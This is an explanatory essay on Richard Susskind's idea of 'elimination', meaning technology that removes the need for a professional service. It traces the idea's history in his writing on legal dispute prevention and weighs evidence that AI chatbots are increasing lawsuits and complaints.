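# Richard Susskind on elimination: using AI to remove the need for a professional service

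## What does Susskind mean by elimination?

Richard Susskind is a British writer on law and technology. He took a doctorate on artificial intelligence and law at Oxford in the 1980s, later advised the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales on technology, and has written about a dozen books, most of them on how computers will affect lawyers and courts. He wrote *How to Think About AI* (2025) for a general audience. Its sixth chapter, "Automation; Innovation; Elimination", separates three uses of technology. Automation makes existing work more efficient, innovation makes new things possible, and elimination removes the need for a service. For example, a hospital that buys a surgical robot automates surgery, while preventing the disease eliminates the need for surgery.

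### Outcomes and processes

The three terms rest on what Susskind calls outcome-thinking, which means judging a service by the result the client wants. Process-thinking focuses instead on how people do the work. In 2017 he opened a talk to two thousand neurosurgeons by telling them that patients do not really want neurosurgeons. Patients want health, he said, and neurosurgeons are the best answer available today for a certain kind of health problem. Susskind (2018), in *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'*, applied the same argument to other occupations. Taxpayers want their figures to reach the authorities in the right form, and fifty million Americans were already filing returns with online tools, with few signs that they missed their tax advisers. Litigants want a fair and final end to their dispute, and a court is one way to get it.

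Many professionals reply that clients will always need a trusted and sympathetic human adviser. Susskind thinks this confuses means with ends. He imagines an affordable vaccine that prevents all cancers, and expects that no one would hold it back to protect the livelihood of oncologists, since "it is not the purpose of ill health to keep doctors employed."

The vaccine is an easy case, and Susskind allows for harder ones. Some ways of working may have value in themselves, though he struggles to find an example and does not accept the courtroom as one. New methods have to be sustainable, which can mean keeping some of the existing workers and processes to supply them. And clients may not want what they need. He calls these qualifications peripheral. The last one looks less peripheral for elimination, because when a safeguard stops a problem from arising, whoever built it has chosen the outcome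 for people who never got to say what they wanted.

In the 2025 book the same two terms also describe attitudes to AI. Marr (2025), in *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It*, quotes Susskind as saying that people who insist machines cannot be creative or exercise judgement are thinking about process, when most developers only want results as good as a human's, however they are achieved. Cross, in *How to Think About AI*, a review for the Law Gazette, says the book uses the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger to represent the two attitudes. Botsford, in *Book review*, for the website Legal Cheek, summarises the lesson for lawyers, which is that clients have no interest in a lawyer's knowledge or reasoning as such. They want to avoid a legal problem, solve one, settle a dispute or be certain of something. A lawyer who thinks only about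 how to handle problems will tend to overlook the client's wish to avoid them.

### Three uses, and surgery as the example

Susskind gave his plainest definitions in June 2025 on the American Arbitration Association podcast *The Systems Will Change Before the Mindsets Do*. He said automation means computerising or optimising an inefficient task, process or activity. In his view, the first 65 years of legal technology were about automation, with lawyers adding machines to their existing procedures.

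Susskind uses "innovation" to mean technology that lets people do things they previously could not, such as giving legal help to those who never had access to it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers almost any new product. Botsford reports the book's example of engineers designing a driverless car rather than a robot to sit in the driver's seat.

On the podcast, Susskind described elimination as the case where technology "eliminates the need for the professional service in the first place". He applied this to law, where he has written about prevention since the 1990s. He wants dispute avoidance, which stops disputes from arising, and dispute containment, which stops existing disputes from escalating. He compares both to putting a fence at the top of a cliff instead of an ambulance at the bottom.

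Surgery shows how the three differ. A robot that does part of the surgeon's work is automation, because the operation still takes place. Non-invasive therapy is innovation, because it gives the patient the same result as surgery with less pain and at lower cost. Preventive medicine is elimination, because it removes the need for surgery. Susskind told Marr that AI systems will increasingly warn of problems early, and he imagines nano-scale monitors that detect a condition before the patient has symptoms. The logic of elimination does not depend on these forecasts, or on AI at all, as the imaginary cancer vaccine shows.

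Whether a change counts as innovation or elimination depends on which service one has in mind. Non-invasive therapy eliminates the need for a surgeon but not the need for treatment, because the patient has still fallen ill and someone still has to treat them. A neurosurgeon might not care whether the illness is treated non-invasively or prevented, since either would put them out of work, but the patient avoids being ill only if it is prevented.

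### The Great Manure Crisis

The chapter takes an example from outside the professions, the Great Manure Crisis of the 1890s. In Botsford's retelling, horse dung had piled up in the world's cities until it endangered everyone. Cars solved the problem by replacing the horses, so no machine was needed to remove the dung.

Susskind refers readers to a fuller version in *A World Without Work* (2020), by his son, the economist Daniel Susskind. The introduction, which Macmillan has put online, describes cities that relied on hundreds of thousands of horses, each dropping fifteen to thirty pounds of manure a day. A New York commentator predicted that manure would pile up as high as third-storey windows, and a London reporter expected nine feet of it in the streets by the mid-twentieth century. By 1912 New York had more cars than horses, and five years later the last horse-drawn tram stopped running.

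London's horse dung was a real problem, but the famous predictions about it are doubtful. Jackson's *Dirty Old London* puts the city's horses in the 1890s at 300,000 and their dung at 1,000 tons a day. Daniel Susskind introduces the predictions with "Apocryphally", a caution that other accounts omit. Morris (2016), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, repeats the third-storey forecast for 1930 and adds that an urban planning conference gave up after three of its ten scheduled days. *The Big Crapple*, from 99% Invisible, also told the conference story, but now carries a note that some details of the crisis and the conference proved unsubstantiated. The nine-foot prediction is usually attributed to The Times of 1894, but nobody has found the article, and the newspaper disowned it in 2018.

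Cities also had ways to deal with manure before the car arrived. A reviewer of *A World Without Work* for UnHerd objects that London and New York were never in danger of being buried, because workers regularly carted the manure off as fertiliser. This overstates how well London managed. Jackson describes contractors there who skimped on the work as transport costs rose and guano and chemical fertilisers undercut the price of dung. The objection fits New York better, at least from 1895, when George Waring took over the city's street cleaning, seventeen years before cars outnumbered horses there. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) reports that he secured a law that kept horses and carts off the streets overnight, and that his uniformed corps cleared a shin-deep layer of waste. According to Urban Archive's *"White Wings" on Parade, ca. 1896*, his men kept the streets cleaner than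 at any earlier time in the city's history.

London also offers an example of prevention that did not involve engines. In the 1840s, a reformer named Charles Cochrane proposed stationing sweepers along each stretch of road all day to remove dung as soon as it fell, so that mud would never build up. The method worked very well but was expensive. When the City of London, the financial district, paid for a trial in 1852, the work needed at least 265 men and cost nearly £12,000, more than double the contractor's usual charge. The City returned to the idea after 1867, using teenage boys paid five shillings a week, and by the 1890s its streets were clean while the rest of London was still muddy. The boys and the smoother new paving began to put the City's crossing-sweepers out of business. These were poor people who cleared a path across the road in the hope of a tip, and without the mud there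 was no need for their service. This is arguably a better example of elimination than the car, and it took more labour to achieve.

The car also brought harms of its own. American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*, an essay from the 1970s, says the early hopes seemed to come true: streets were cleaner, there were fewer flies and goods were cheaper to move. Smog followed. The essay leaves open whether the horse or the car was the worse polluter, because the cities had changed so much. Miner, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Car harm*, estimate that motor vehicles now cause about 1.67 million deaths a year through crashes and some forms of pollution, or one death in 34, and that they have killed 60 to 80 million people since their invention. Miner and colleagues set out to count harms and do not weigh them against what people gain from cars, or against the diseases that flies once carried from manure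 heaps. Still, these harms belong in any account that uses the story as an example of technology making a problem disappear.

A line of work can still lose its purpose without anyone building a machine to do it. Machines swept up dung in London from the 1840s and in New York from 1855, and they were automation in Susskind's sense. But an observer in 1890 who asked which of a street sweeper's tasks a machine might take over would have focused on those machines and overlooked the car, which replaced the horses that produced the dung.

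The parallel with law is loose, however, because people bought cars to get around, whereas someone who builds a system to prevent disputes intends to prevent them. Jackson calls the cleaner streets incidental, although by the 1900s American health officials were campaigning against horses because they dirtied the streets. Daniel Susskind draws a different lesson from the story, following the economist Wassily Leontief, which is that engines pushed horses out of economic life and computers might one day do the same to human workers.

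### What exactly disappears?

Accounts of Susskind's idea differ on what is eliminated. On the American Arbitration Association's podcast, he spoke of removing the need for the professional service. In an interview with Marr published the same month, he described "elimination of the tasks for which the human service used to exist". Botsford, a reviewer, paraphrases the idea as AI getting rid of the problems that people are trying to solve. The difference hardly matters in the case of the car, which ended the need for sweepers, the sweeping and the dung, but it does matter in other cases.

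Online courts can eliminate a professional task without eliminating the need behind it. In the version that Susskind described in 2018, the parties submit their evidence and arguments electronically, and a human judge sends back a binding decision the same way. He wrote that this leaves the oral advocacy of court lawyers "eliminated from the process", but the parties still have a dispute that someone needs to decide. UnHerd's reviewer gives a similar example, the smart meter, which sends in readings so that no meter reader has to visit, though the supplier still needs the readings.

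| Case | Does the professional's task go? | Does the need for the service go? | Does the problem go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic surgery | Partly | No | No |
| Non-invasive therapy | Yes | For surgery, not for treatment | No |
| Online court | Oral advocacy does | For a speech, not for a ruling | No |
| Smart meter | Yes | For a visit, not for a reading | No |
| Dispute containment | Yes | Yes | No, but it stays small |
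| Cancer vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wording about tasks is too broad if "tasks" means the things a professional does all day. All successful automation takes some task away from a person, so elimination would include automation, the category it is supposed to contrast with. Botsford's wording is too narrow. It covers the vaccine but excludes dispute containment, where a dispute arises but goes no further, and Susskind explicitly puts containment alongside avoidance when he explains elimination.

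That leaves the podcast's definition, if we take "in the first place" seriously. From here on, elimination means that technology removes the need for a professional service in the first place, either because the problem never arises or because it stops before anyone needs a professional. If the client still has the need and something new meets it, as with tax software, non-invasive therapy or an online court, the change is automation or innovation, even if it puts many professionals out of work.

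## Where did the idea come from?

Susskind has argued since 1996 that technology should prevent legal problems, but he seems to have adopted "elimination" as his general name for this only in 2025. Over those years he proposed preventing them through online guidance, rules inside computer systems, a new kind of court and finally AI.

### Guidance before the dispute

In *The Future of Law*, Susskind (1996) began with a story about a power-tool maker. The company shows its new executives a picture of a drill and asks if this is what it sells. They suppose so, but the next slide shows a hole in a wall, which is what the customers want. Susskind was describing outcome-thinking two decades before the neurosurgeons heard it. He was still telling the story in 2017, by then naming the company as Black & Decker, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The robots are taking over, and the legal profession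 is not immune* (2017).

People who go to a lawyer want a will, a divorce or the repayment of a debt. Susskind thought that few of them would mind getting legal help in some other form if it were cheaper, quicker or better. He predicted that law would turn from an advisory service into an information service. Lawyers would prepare guidance once for many people to use, rather than advise each client separately and usually charge for the time. The price of the guidance would then have little to do with the hours spent preparing it. In *Future Perfect?*, a review of Susskind's book, Widdison (1996) describes a fixed charge for each use. The client becomes a "user", the lawyer a "legal information engineer", and the company selling the service need not be a law firm.

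People who pay a lawyer by the hour have a reason to put off seeing one until something has gone wrong. If they can check the law at little cost, they can do so before they sign a lease or dismiss an employee, while there is still time to avoid a dispute. Susskind therefore expected the new services to concentrate on "dispute pre-emption" instead of dispute resolution. He also expected legal risk management, finding and reducing possible legal problems before they occur, to replace much of the work of solving them afterwards.

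Cheap guidance would also reach what he called the "latent legal market", the people who have legal questions but find law firms too expensive or impractical to consult. In his 2025 terms, serving these people is innovation, and only pre-emption is elimination. In the 1996 book, he expected the same online services to achieve both, which may be one reason he took so long to distinguish them.

Susskind guessed that the main change would take about twenty years. Fifteen years on, in the Society for Computers and Law's *Towards ‘Open Lawyering’* (2011), Jeremy Newton, a director of a law firm specialising in IT contracts, checked the predictions. Newton agreed that lawyers were moving towards risk management and dispute pre-emption, but he thought this had more to do with commercial sense than with technology. Plenty of good guidance was available online, much of it free, but his business clients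 seldom wanted to use it themselves. He conceded that clients of a specialist law firm are a self-selected group, and that people who need to write a will or have a consumer complaint might behave differently. His evidence therefore counts against Susskind's explanation in the case of businesses that already have lawyers, but has little bearing on the latent legal market.

Susskind assessed himself more kindly in Legal Talk Network's *Richard Susskind How Technology Will Change Justice* (2020), saying he had the direction roughly right but the timing wrong by about five years.

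### Rules inside the system

People have to suspect a legal problem before they look up online guidance, which limits how well it can prevent disputes. Embedded legal knowledge avoids this problem because designers build legal rules into a system or process, so people comply without seeking separate advice. Susskind wrote in 1996 that IT would help to "integrate the law with business and domestic life". In *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), he listed embedded legal knowledge among the technologies that would disrupt legal practice, and he ended a chapter called "Resolving and Avoiding Disputes" with a section on avoidance.

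A group chaired by Susskind gave a simple example in the Civil Justice Council's *Online Dispute Resolution for Low Value Civil Claims* (2015). The group suggested building an online court's procedural rules into its forms. Users could not continue until the form complied, so nobody would need a lawyer to check it. The example is modest, because the form prevents procedural mistakes but not the grievance that brought the user to court.

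A few months before *The End of Lawyers?* came out, Susskind spoke to a conference of the Law Society of Scotland. *The future* (Nicholson, 2008) reports that part of the speech had the heading "Automation v Innovation". Susskind already used the two words much as he does in the 2025 book. His main example of innovation was the cash machine. Bank customers could already withdraw money before cash machines existed, so the new service was presumably being able to do it without a cashier and after the branch had closed.

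The same speech described five stages through which legal work gets cheaper. The work starts as bespoke, which a lawyer does once and never reuses, passes through standard, systematised and packaged forms, and ends as a commodity whose price tends towards zero. Even the last stage is not elimination, because a client who gets a contract for almost nothing still needed a contract.

Susskind came closer to elimination in another remark that Nicholson reports. He said that if medicine could get rid of all illness, no one would preserve a little of it for doctors' sake. This was an earlier form of the cancer vaccine example he used in 2018. In 2008 he used it to criticise lawyers who confuse the public interest with their own, and he did not present it as a third use of technology.

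### From three layers to four

In the 2015 report, Susskind's group made prevention part of a proposal for the courts of England and Wales. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body under the senior judge Lord Dyson, had asked the group to study online dispute resolution for claims under £25,000. The group complained that "access to justice" had come to mean quicker and cheaper ways of resolving disputes. It wanted the term to also cover dispute containment and dispute avoidance, and argued that the state put far too little effort into either.

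It recommended an online court with three tiers, one for each aim:

- **Avoidance.** A free online service would help people to classify their problem and understand their rights and options.
- **Containment.** Trained facilitators would review the papers online and help the parties to negotiate, with some automated negotiation alongside.
- **Resolution.** Judges would decide the remaining cases, mostly on electronic papers, and their decisions would be binding.

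The group expected few cases to reach the judges. It modelled the second tier on the Financial Ombudsman Service, where adjudicators dealt with 90% of the workload and the rest went on to an ombudsman. So people would do most of the work of containing disputes, and the technology would let them do it remotely.

The group hoped that this would be the law's "fluoride moment". Fluoride in the water supply had greatly reduced the need for dental work on tooth decay, and investment in avoidance and containment might similarly reduce the need for court cases. Fluoride is a good example of elimination but a poor match for the first tier. It protects people who simply drink the water, whereas the online service helps only those who visit it, and most would visit because they already had a grievance. Embedded rules are much more like fluoride, but the group mentioned them only briefly, as a way to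 get forms filled in correctly.

Elsewhere in the report, the group repeated the contrast from 2008 between grafting IT onto existing court procedures, which often produced "mess for less", and using it to deliver services in entirely new ways. The group had now put automation, innovation and dispute avoidance in one document, but avoidance belonged to a separate scheme about access to justice.

Susskind added a fourth layer, "legal health promotion", in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019). In his infolaw review of the book, Nick Holmes explains that this layer gives people access to the opportunities that the law creates. If dispute avoidance is like vaccination, legal health promotion is roughly like exercise. For example, it can help someone learn that they are entitled to a benefit, even if they had no dispute to avoid. It does not fit under elimination because it leads people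 to use the law more.

A reviewer with years of experience in the field found the four layers confusing. He objected that online dispute resolution already covers all of them in some way, that courts do not plan their services like this, and that "containment" is a bad name for mediation. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the layers describe aims and one system can serve several. Susskind's group intended this when it asked for the three tiers to share a platform. The complaint about the name is fairer, since mediators often try to settle a dispute completely, not just stop it growing. Susskind has kept the word, and used it in 2025 to explain elimination.

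### Preventive and proactive law

Lawyers had been writing about prevention long before Susskind. In *A Proactive Approach to Law*, Haapio (2010) traces the idea to Louis M. Brown, an American attorney and law professor who published *Preventive Law* in 1950. Brown observed that avoiding trouble usually costs less than getting out of it. He also compared law with medicine and advised people to see an attorney "when you're legally healthy".

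A related movement, proactive law, began in Finland in the late 1990s, when academics, lawyers and business clients tried to improve how companies make contracts. Their first tools and training were for quality and project managers. The founders thought lawyers spent too much effort on what would happen if a deal failed, and too little on helping it succeed. The Nordic School of Proactive Law followed in 2004, and in 2009 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, recommended the approach for lawmaking in general. Haapio, who took part in the movement, divides it into a preventive side, which stops problems from arising, and a "promotive" side, which encourages what is desirable. She compares the two with disease prevention and health promotion. Nine years later, Susskind made almost the same division between dispute avoidance and legal health promotion.

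It is not clear that he took it from there. He mentions neither movement in the introduction to *The Future of Law*, though he says he has confined his more theoretical sources to the references at the end of the book. The 2015 report cites only one published work for its division of access to justice, Susskind's own *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013). The comparison with medicine is obvious enough that several people could have thought of it independently.

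The older movements also give lawyers a larger role in prevention than Susskind does. Brown's client sees an attorney earlier, and Haapio's lawyers join project teams and help design the contract. Both approaches may prevent the dispute, but they rely on lawyers to do so, and Haapio expects lawyers to benefit greatly. Susskind wants prevention to happen largely without them. Under this report's definition of elimination, preventive law removes the need for a litigator but creates a need for an adviser, while Susskind's version removes the need for both if the technology works.

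### The third term

For years after 2008, Susskind continued to speak of two uses of technology. In *Richard Susskind Q&A*, Lippe interviewed him about *The Future of the Professions*, the 2015 book he wrote with his son Daniel. Susskind said that technology would "automate" some legal work and "innovate" in the rest. He counted a video call with a client as automation and an online system that produces legal documents as innovation, because the system removed the lawyer. Such a system would be innovation rather than elimination under his 2025 definitions, since the client still needs the document.

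After the release of ChatGPT he began to connect prevention with AI. Legal Futures' *Susskind* quotes him as saying that some of the most exciting possibilities lay in using AI for "dispute avoidance rather than dispute resolution", just as the greatest gains in medicine might come from prevention. In October 2024 he told an event in Dublin that the real opportunity for the profession was "preventative lawyering". But the Law Society of Ireland's report of the talk, *AI could be ‘first level of ADR’, event hears* (2024), names only two categories, automation and innovation. The third, elimination, seems to date from *How to Think About AI* itself.

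The new term, "elimination", made prevention a general category. Susskind had applied outcome-thinking to every profession by 2018, but when he talked about prevention, he was usually discussing law and using medicine as a comparison. In 2025 preventive medicine and dispute avoidance both became examples of elimination, and one could look for others in accountancy or architecture.

The other change is that AI is now the means. For Susskind this was partly a return to his early work. He told the American Arbitration Association that in the 1980s he helped develop a commercial AI system for lawyers, a decision tree with more than two million paths. In *The Future of Law* he admitted he had once thought widespread use of such systems was "just around the corner". On Oxford University Press's blog, he accepts the charge that he writes the same book every four years or so, but says the technologies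 have changed.

Generative AI helps with one weakness of the 1996 plan, that people often cannot tell what kind of legal problem they have. Susskind expects AI systems to ask them questions until the problem is clear. According to Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, he also predicts in the 30th anniversary edition of *The Future of Law* that by the early 2030s most of these systems will work without human supervision, and that the legal businesses that thrive will be the ones that build them. These businesses would employ people to do the work of the 1996 plan's legal information engineers, under another job title.

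Most of this is about giving people legal help without a lawyer, which fits Susskind's definition of innovation. He is much less specific about elimination. On the podcast he said that there will be fewer disputes "if we get the tools right", but he did not say what the tools would be.

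## Can AI prevent legal disputes, and should it?

Susskind was a little more specific about the tools in a 2026 interview on the podcast *Axiom Insights on Legal Tech*. He told its audience of in-house lawyers that companies would build compliance into their systems and that AI agents would search those systems for early signs of trouble. A third method is his oldest proposal, giving people guidance before a conflict becomes entrenched.

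### Three methods

Built-in compliance works at the moment someone acts. In payroll, for example, a designer turns the minimum wage rule into a condition that software can test. The software then checks every payment and blocks any that would put someone's hourly pay below the minimum. This involves no prediction and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, which is why Susskind expects companies to manage without "humans in the loop" to check that their systems comply.

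The main weakness of such a system is that people can give it wrong data or rules. If a manager records fewer hours than the staff worked, unlawfully low pay looks lawful. If a company wrongly treats a worker as an independent contractor, the software never checks that worker's pay. If a designer misreads a rule, or nobody updates the software when the law changes, it repeats the mistake in every payment until someone complains. Software also can't check many legal duties against a fixed threshold, because they depend on whether someone behaved reasonably.

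Australia's workplace tribunal is developing a similar but more cautious method. According to the Fair Work Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026), an AI assistant will compare clauses in proposed enterprise agreements, which set pay and conditions for a workforce, and flag possible problems before approval. Specialist staff will review its findings, and a member of the Commission will still decide whether to approve the agreement. The stated aim is efficiency, but catching a defect before approval also spares employees a later dispute over it.

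Early-warning agents look for risk before anyone has broken a rule. In a supply contract, an agent might read the emails, invoices and delivery records, notice late deliveries and part-paid bills, and compare them with what came before past disputes. It then sends a warning. To prevent the dispute, a person still has to ring the supplier and sort out the problem. The method fails if the agent misses the signs, if it warns so often that managers stop reading, or if nobody has the authority to fix the problem. Staff who know that software reads their messages may also have awkward conversations elsewhere, where the agent can't detect them.

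Guidance depends on the person with the problem seeking it. For example, a tenant tells an AI system that their landlord has kept the deposit. The system asks questions until it can identify the legal issue, then explains the tenant's rights and options. The tenant sends a polite letter quoting the rule, and the landlord pays. This fails if the tenant asks too late or the advice is wrong. Guidance can also start a dispute, because some tenants will learn from the same explanation that they have a claim worth bringing.

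### The cost of false alarms

When few contracts end in disputes, most early warnings can be false alarms, as an invented example shows. A company has 10,000 contracts, of which 100 will end in a dispute. Its detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The company gets 80 correct warnings, misses 20 disputes, and gets 495 false alarms (5% of the 9,900 harmless contracts). Only 80 of the 575 warnings, or about 14%, are right.

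Suppose each warning takes two hours to review, at £100 an hour. The reviews then cost £115,000. If timely phone calls avert half of the 80 disputes, the company pays £2,875 for each dispute avoided. That is well worth it for construction contracts but probably not for office stationery. False alarms can also do harm that is harder to price. A supplier who gets a worried call about a good relationship may start to worry too, and a manager whose last six warnings came to nothing may ignore the next one.

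| Contracts that will end in dispute | Harmless contracts wrongly flagged | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10,000 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 100 in 10,000 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 5% | 8 | about 500 | under 2% |

Cutting the false flags to 1% helps a lot. Catching all 100 disputes while still flagging 5% of the rest would raise the share of flags that are real disputes to only 17%. The last row is awkward for Susskind's vision, because each warning is worth less as a company gets better at avoiding disputes by other means.

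It is also hard to tell whether the detector works. If a manager calls the supplier and no dispute follows, the call may have prevented one or the alarm may have been false. In this example, 86% of the flagged contracts would have ended without a dispute anyway, so a detector that prevented nothing could still look successful. The company could test it by acting on a random half of the warnings and comparing the number of disputes in each half, though few managers would want to ignore the other warnings.

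### What platforms and tribunals can show

The same difficulty affects the usual success stories. In 2015, Susskind's Civil Justice Council group pointed to eBay, where traders were resolving some 60 million disagreements a year online. No court could match that volume, but in each case the buyer or seller had already complained. The figure is evidence of low-cost resolution, and perhaps of containment, but it doesn't measure how many disagreements were prevented.

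British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal comes closer to dispute avoidance. In *The New New Courts*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2017) describe it as an online tribunal, created by legislation, for small claims of up to C$5,000 and certain disputes between neighbours. Its free tool, the Solution Explorer, asks people scripted questions and suggests what they can do before they file. Some visitors who never file will have solved their problem, but others will have given up or never had a case, and a count of them would not separate these groups. The tool's scripted questions are also very different from the AI that Susskind now has in mind.

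In a more recent trial, the Fair Work Commission has a team of dispute resolution officers who contact both sides of some workplace disputes within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and try to settle the matter informally. The Commission reports that many cases can finish quickly this way, and it has extended the pilot to September 2026. This is dispute containment in Susskind's sense, but it relies on people, and the early results are qualitative.

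None of this isolates disputes that AI prevented. The evidence that AI increases disputes is a good deal stronger.

### More claims

For two decades, the share of American federal civil cases outside the prison system that involved someone without a lawyer stayed close to 11%. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that it reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, as the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in simpler types of case, such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and there was almost none in fields like patents.

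These cases also take up more of the courts' time. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record every motion, response and order, during the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court than before generative AI. Most of the increase came from there being more cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. The cases took about as long to finish as before.

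Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's paper cannot prove that AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy largely agree, calling their work descriptive and saying only that the pattern is hard to explain unless AI played some part.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, get somewhat closer to a causal estimate by using prisoners as a comparison group, since prisoners file in the same courts but presumably have less access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoner petitions by 2025, or 5.7 points after they allowed for an earlier upward trend. The comparison would mislead if something else had changed for only one group. Zhang and colleagues work for an AI company, though their court figures do not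 depend on its products.

They also offer a simple model of why cheaper drafting leads to more lawsuits. Someone without a lawyer will consider suing if

*v* ≥ (1 − *a*)*d* / *π*

where *v* is what the claim is worth, *d* is the cost of the drafting effort, *a* is the share of that effort that AI saves, and *π* is the chance of winning. Say the effort is worth $1,000 and the chance of winning is 20%. Without AI, the claim has to be worth at least $5,000. If AI halves the effort, $2,500 is enough, and people with claims between those amounts now have a reason to go to court. The model also allows for people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, but Shah and Levy found no fall in the number of cases brought by lawyers, so many of the new plaintiffs have probably not switched.

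AI may be bringing more people to court without helping them win. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) searched complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, mostly in civil rights and other federal statutory cases, for signs of AI drafting. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with such signs, against 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often. The flagged complaints cited more law and came disproportionately from first-time filers. The higher dismissal rate does not show that AI made the cases worse, since it may have attracted people whose cases were already weak. Levy told MLex, for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that self-represented litigants still very rarely win, so the gain in access to justice is unclear.

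Cohen-Sasson's figures also don't fully support the case against AI, because the AI drafting detected is too rare to explain the whole rise in self-represented lawsuits. Self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% to 16.94% of all filings, and that increase accounts for about a third of the later self-represented cases. But after allowing for false positives, only 13.9% of the complaints written without a court form showed signs of AI drafting. Either the detector misses a lot of AI help, which is likely if people ask a chatbot whether to sue and then write the complaint themselves, or something else contributed to the rise.

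Evidence from other countries points in the same direction but is weaker. In *Exposure draft of the Commission’s Guidance Note*, Hatcher (2026), the president of the Fair Work Commission, expected its workload to have grown by over 70% in three years. He inferred that AI was the main cause, because dismissal claims used to follow the labour market and stopped doing so around the time chatbots became popular. He also warned that chatbots can overstate a claim's prospects and likely compensation. Shannon and Rothfield (2026), in *Drowning in dismissal claims*, report preliminary research by the Commission in which 40 to 50% of dismissal applicants used AI to prepare and lodge their claims. The research does not show how many of them would have claimed without it.

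The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 54% more complaints in 2025. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026), the office attributed the increase partly to AI tools that suggested the ombudsman to people looking for help. Susskind wanted guidance to tell people about remedies they did not know they had, and in this case such guidance led to more complaints.

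Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use "flooding" for surges in the number or complexity of requests to public bodies. They collected 84 cases in 11 countries in which the public body or a credible observer blamed AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that nine in ten cases involved longer or more complex requests and 60% involved more requests. In one German social court case, the submissions exceeded 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues chose cases because someone had blamed AI, so the collection cannot show how common flooding is or prove that AI caused it, as Schmitz acknowledges.

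British evidence that AI is increasing claims and complaints needs particular care. Judges describe AI's contribution to the complexity of claims as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), although Scottish Legal News ran the more confident headline *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

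These findings do not refute Susskind's forecast. Most of them concern people who turn to general-purpose chatbots after something has gone wrong, whereas built-in compliance and early-warning agents would work inside the organisations that cause the problems. Court records also leave out people who decided not to sue because of a chatbot's advice. But in the federal courts any such effect was too small to stop filings from rising, and chatbots are the only form of legal AI that the public has adopted on a large scale. A self-represented plaintiff still needs a judge, and the other side usually needs a lawyer. Susskind told Axiom that the need for legal help is growing because the world is becoming more complicated and more regulated.

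### What disputes are good for

"Against Settlement", a 1984 article by the American legal scholar Owen Fiss, gives a reason for regret if AI tools improve enough to make disputes rare. Fiss argued that judges resolve disputes and also interpret the values in statutes and constitutions and give them force. When parties settle, they may get peace, but everyone else loses the ruling. Hazel Genn, a British scholar of civil justice, argued in her 2008 Hamlyn Lectures that published decisions guide people who never go to court, and that the prospect of a judgment gives a stronger party a reason to bargain fairly.

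Fiss and Genn were writing mainly about settlement, where the alleged wrong has already happened. When payroll software pays everyone correctly, there is no wrong to hide from the public. Their argument applies better to dispute containment, and to rules built into software where the law is unsettled. Uber's contracts treated its British drivers as independent contractors, and payroll software that followed those contracts would have left the drivers out of its minimum-wage check. The drivers got the minimum wage and holiday pay because some of them sued, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that they were workers.

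That does not mean every dispute should reach a judge. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh quote the legal scholar Marc Galanter, who suspected that a world where courts fully decided every dispute would be "monstrous in its own way". The public also learns very little from disputes over deposits after the first few.

One limit that Susskind placed on outcome-thinking in 2018 was that some things are valuable in themselves, apart from the outcomes they produce. Fiss's and Genn's arguments do not depend on the courtroom being valuable in that way. A precedent is an outcome, and most of the people who benefit from it were not parties to the case. Outcome-thinking can take account of them if it includes outcomes for people other than the client.

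His second limit, that a new method may still need parts of the old one, helps the critics more. Designers of built-in rules need court rulings to learn what an unclear statute means. Nobody knows how many cases that takes, and the number may be small. Which cases reach court also matters, because a company has the strongest reason to avoid an important case when it expects to lose. If companies control prevention, the first disputes to disappear could be those the public most needs a court to decide.

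The legal theorist Roger Brownsword has a different worry about what he calls "technological management", the use of designs that make an unwanted act impossible, where a law would only forbid it. People can break a law, argue that it does not apply to them, or disobey it openly to show that it is unjust, but a design may leave them none of these options. Few people will miss an employer's freedom to underpay staff. But software that automatically takes rent from a tenant's account would do so even in a month when the boiler has failed and the tenant has a legal right to withhold some of it. The software would prevent a dispute about arrears by taking away the tenant's bargaining power. Giving tenants a way to object would solve this, but someone would then have to hear the objections, which would bring back part of the service that the software was supposed to eliminate.

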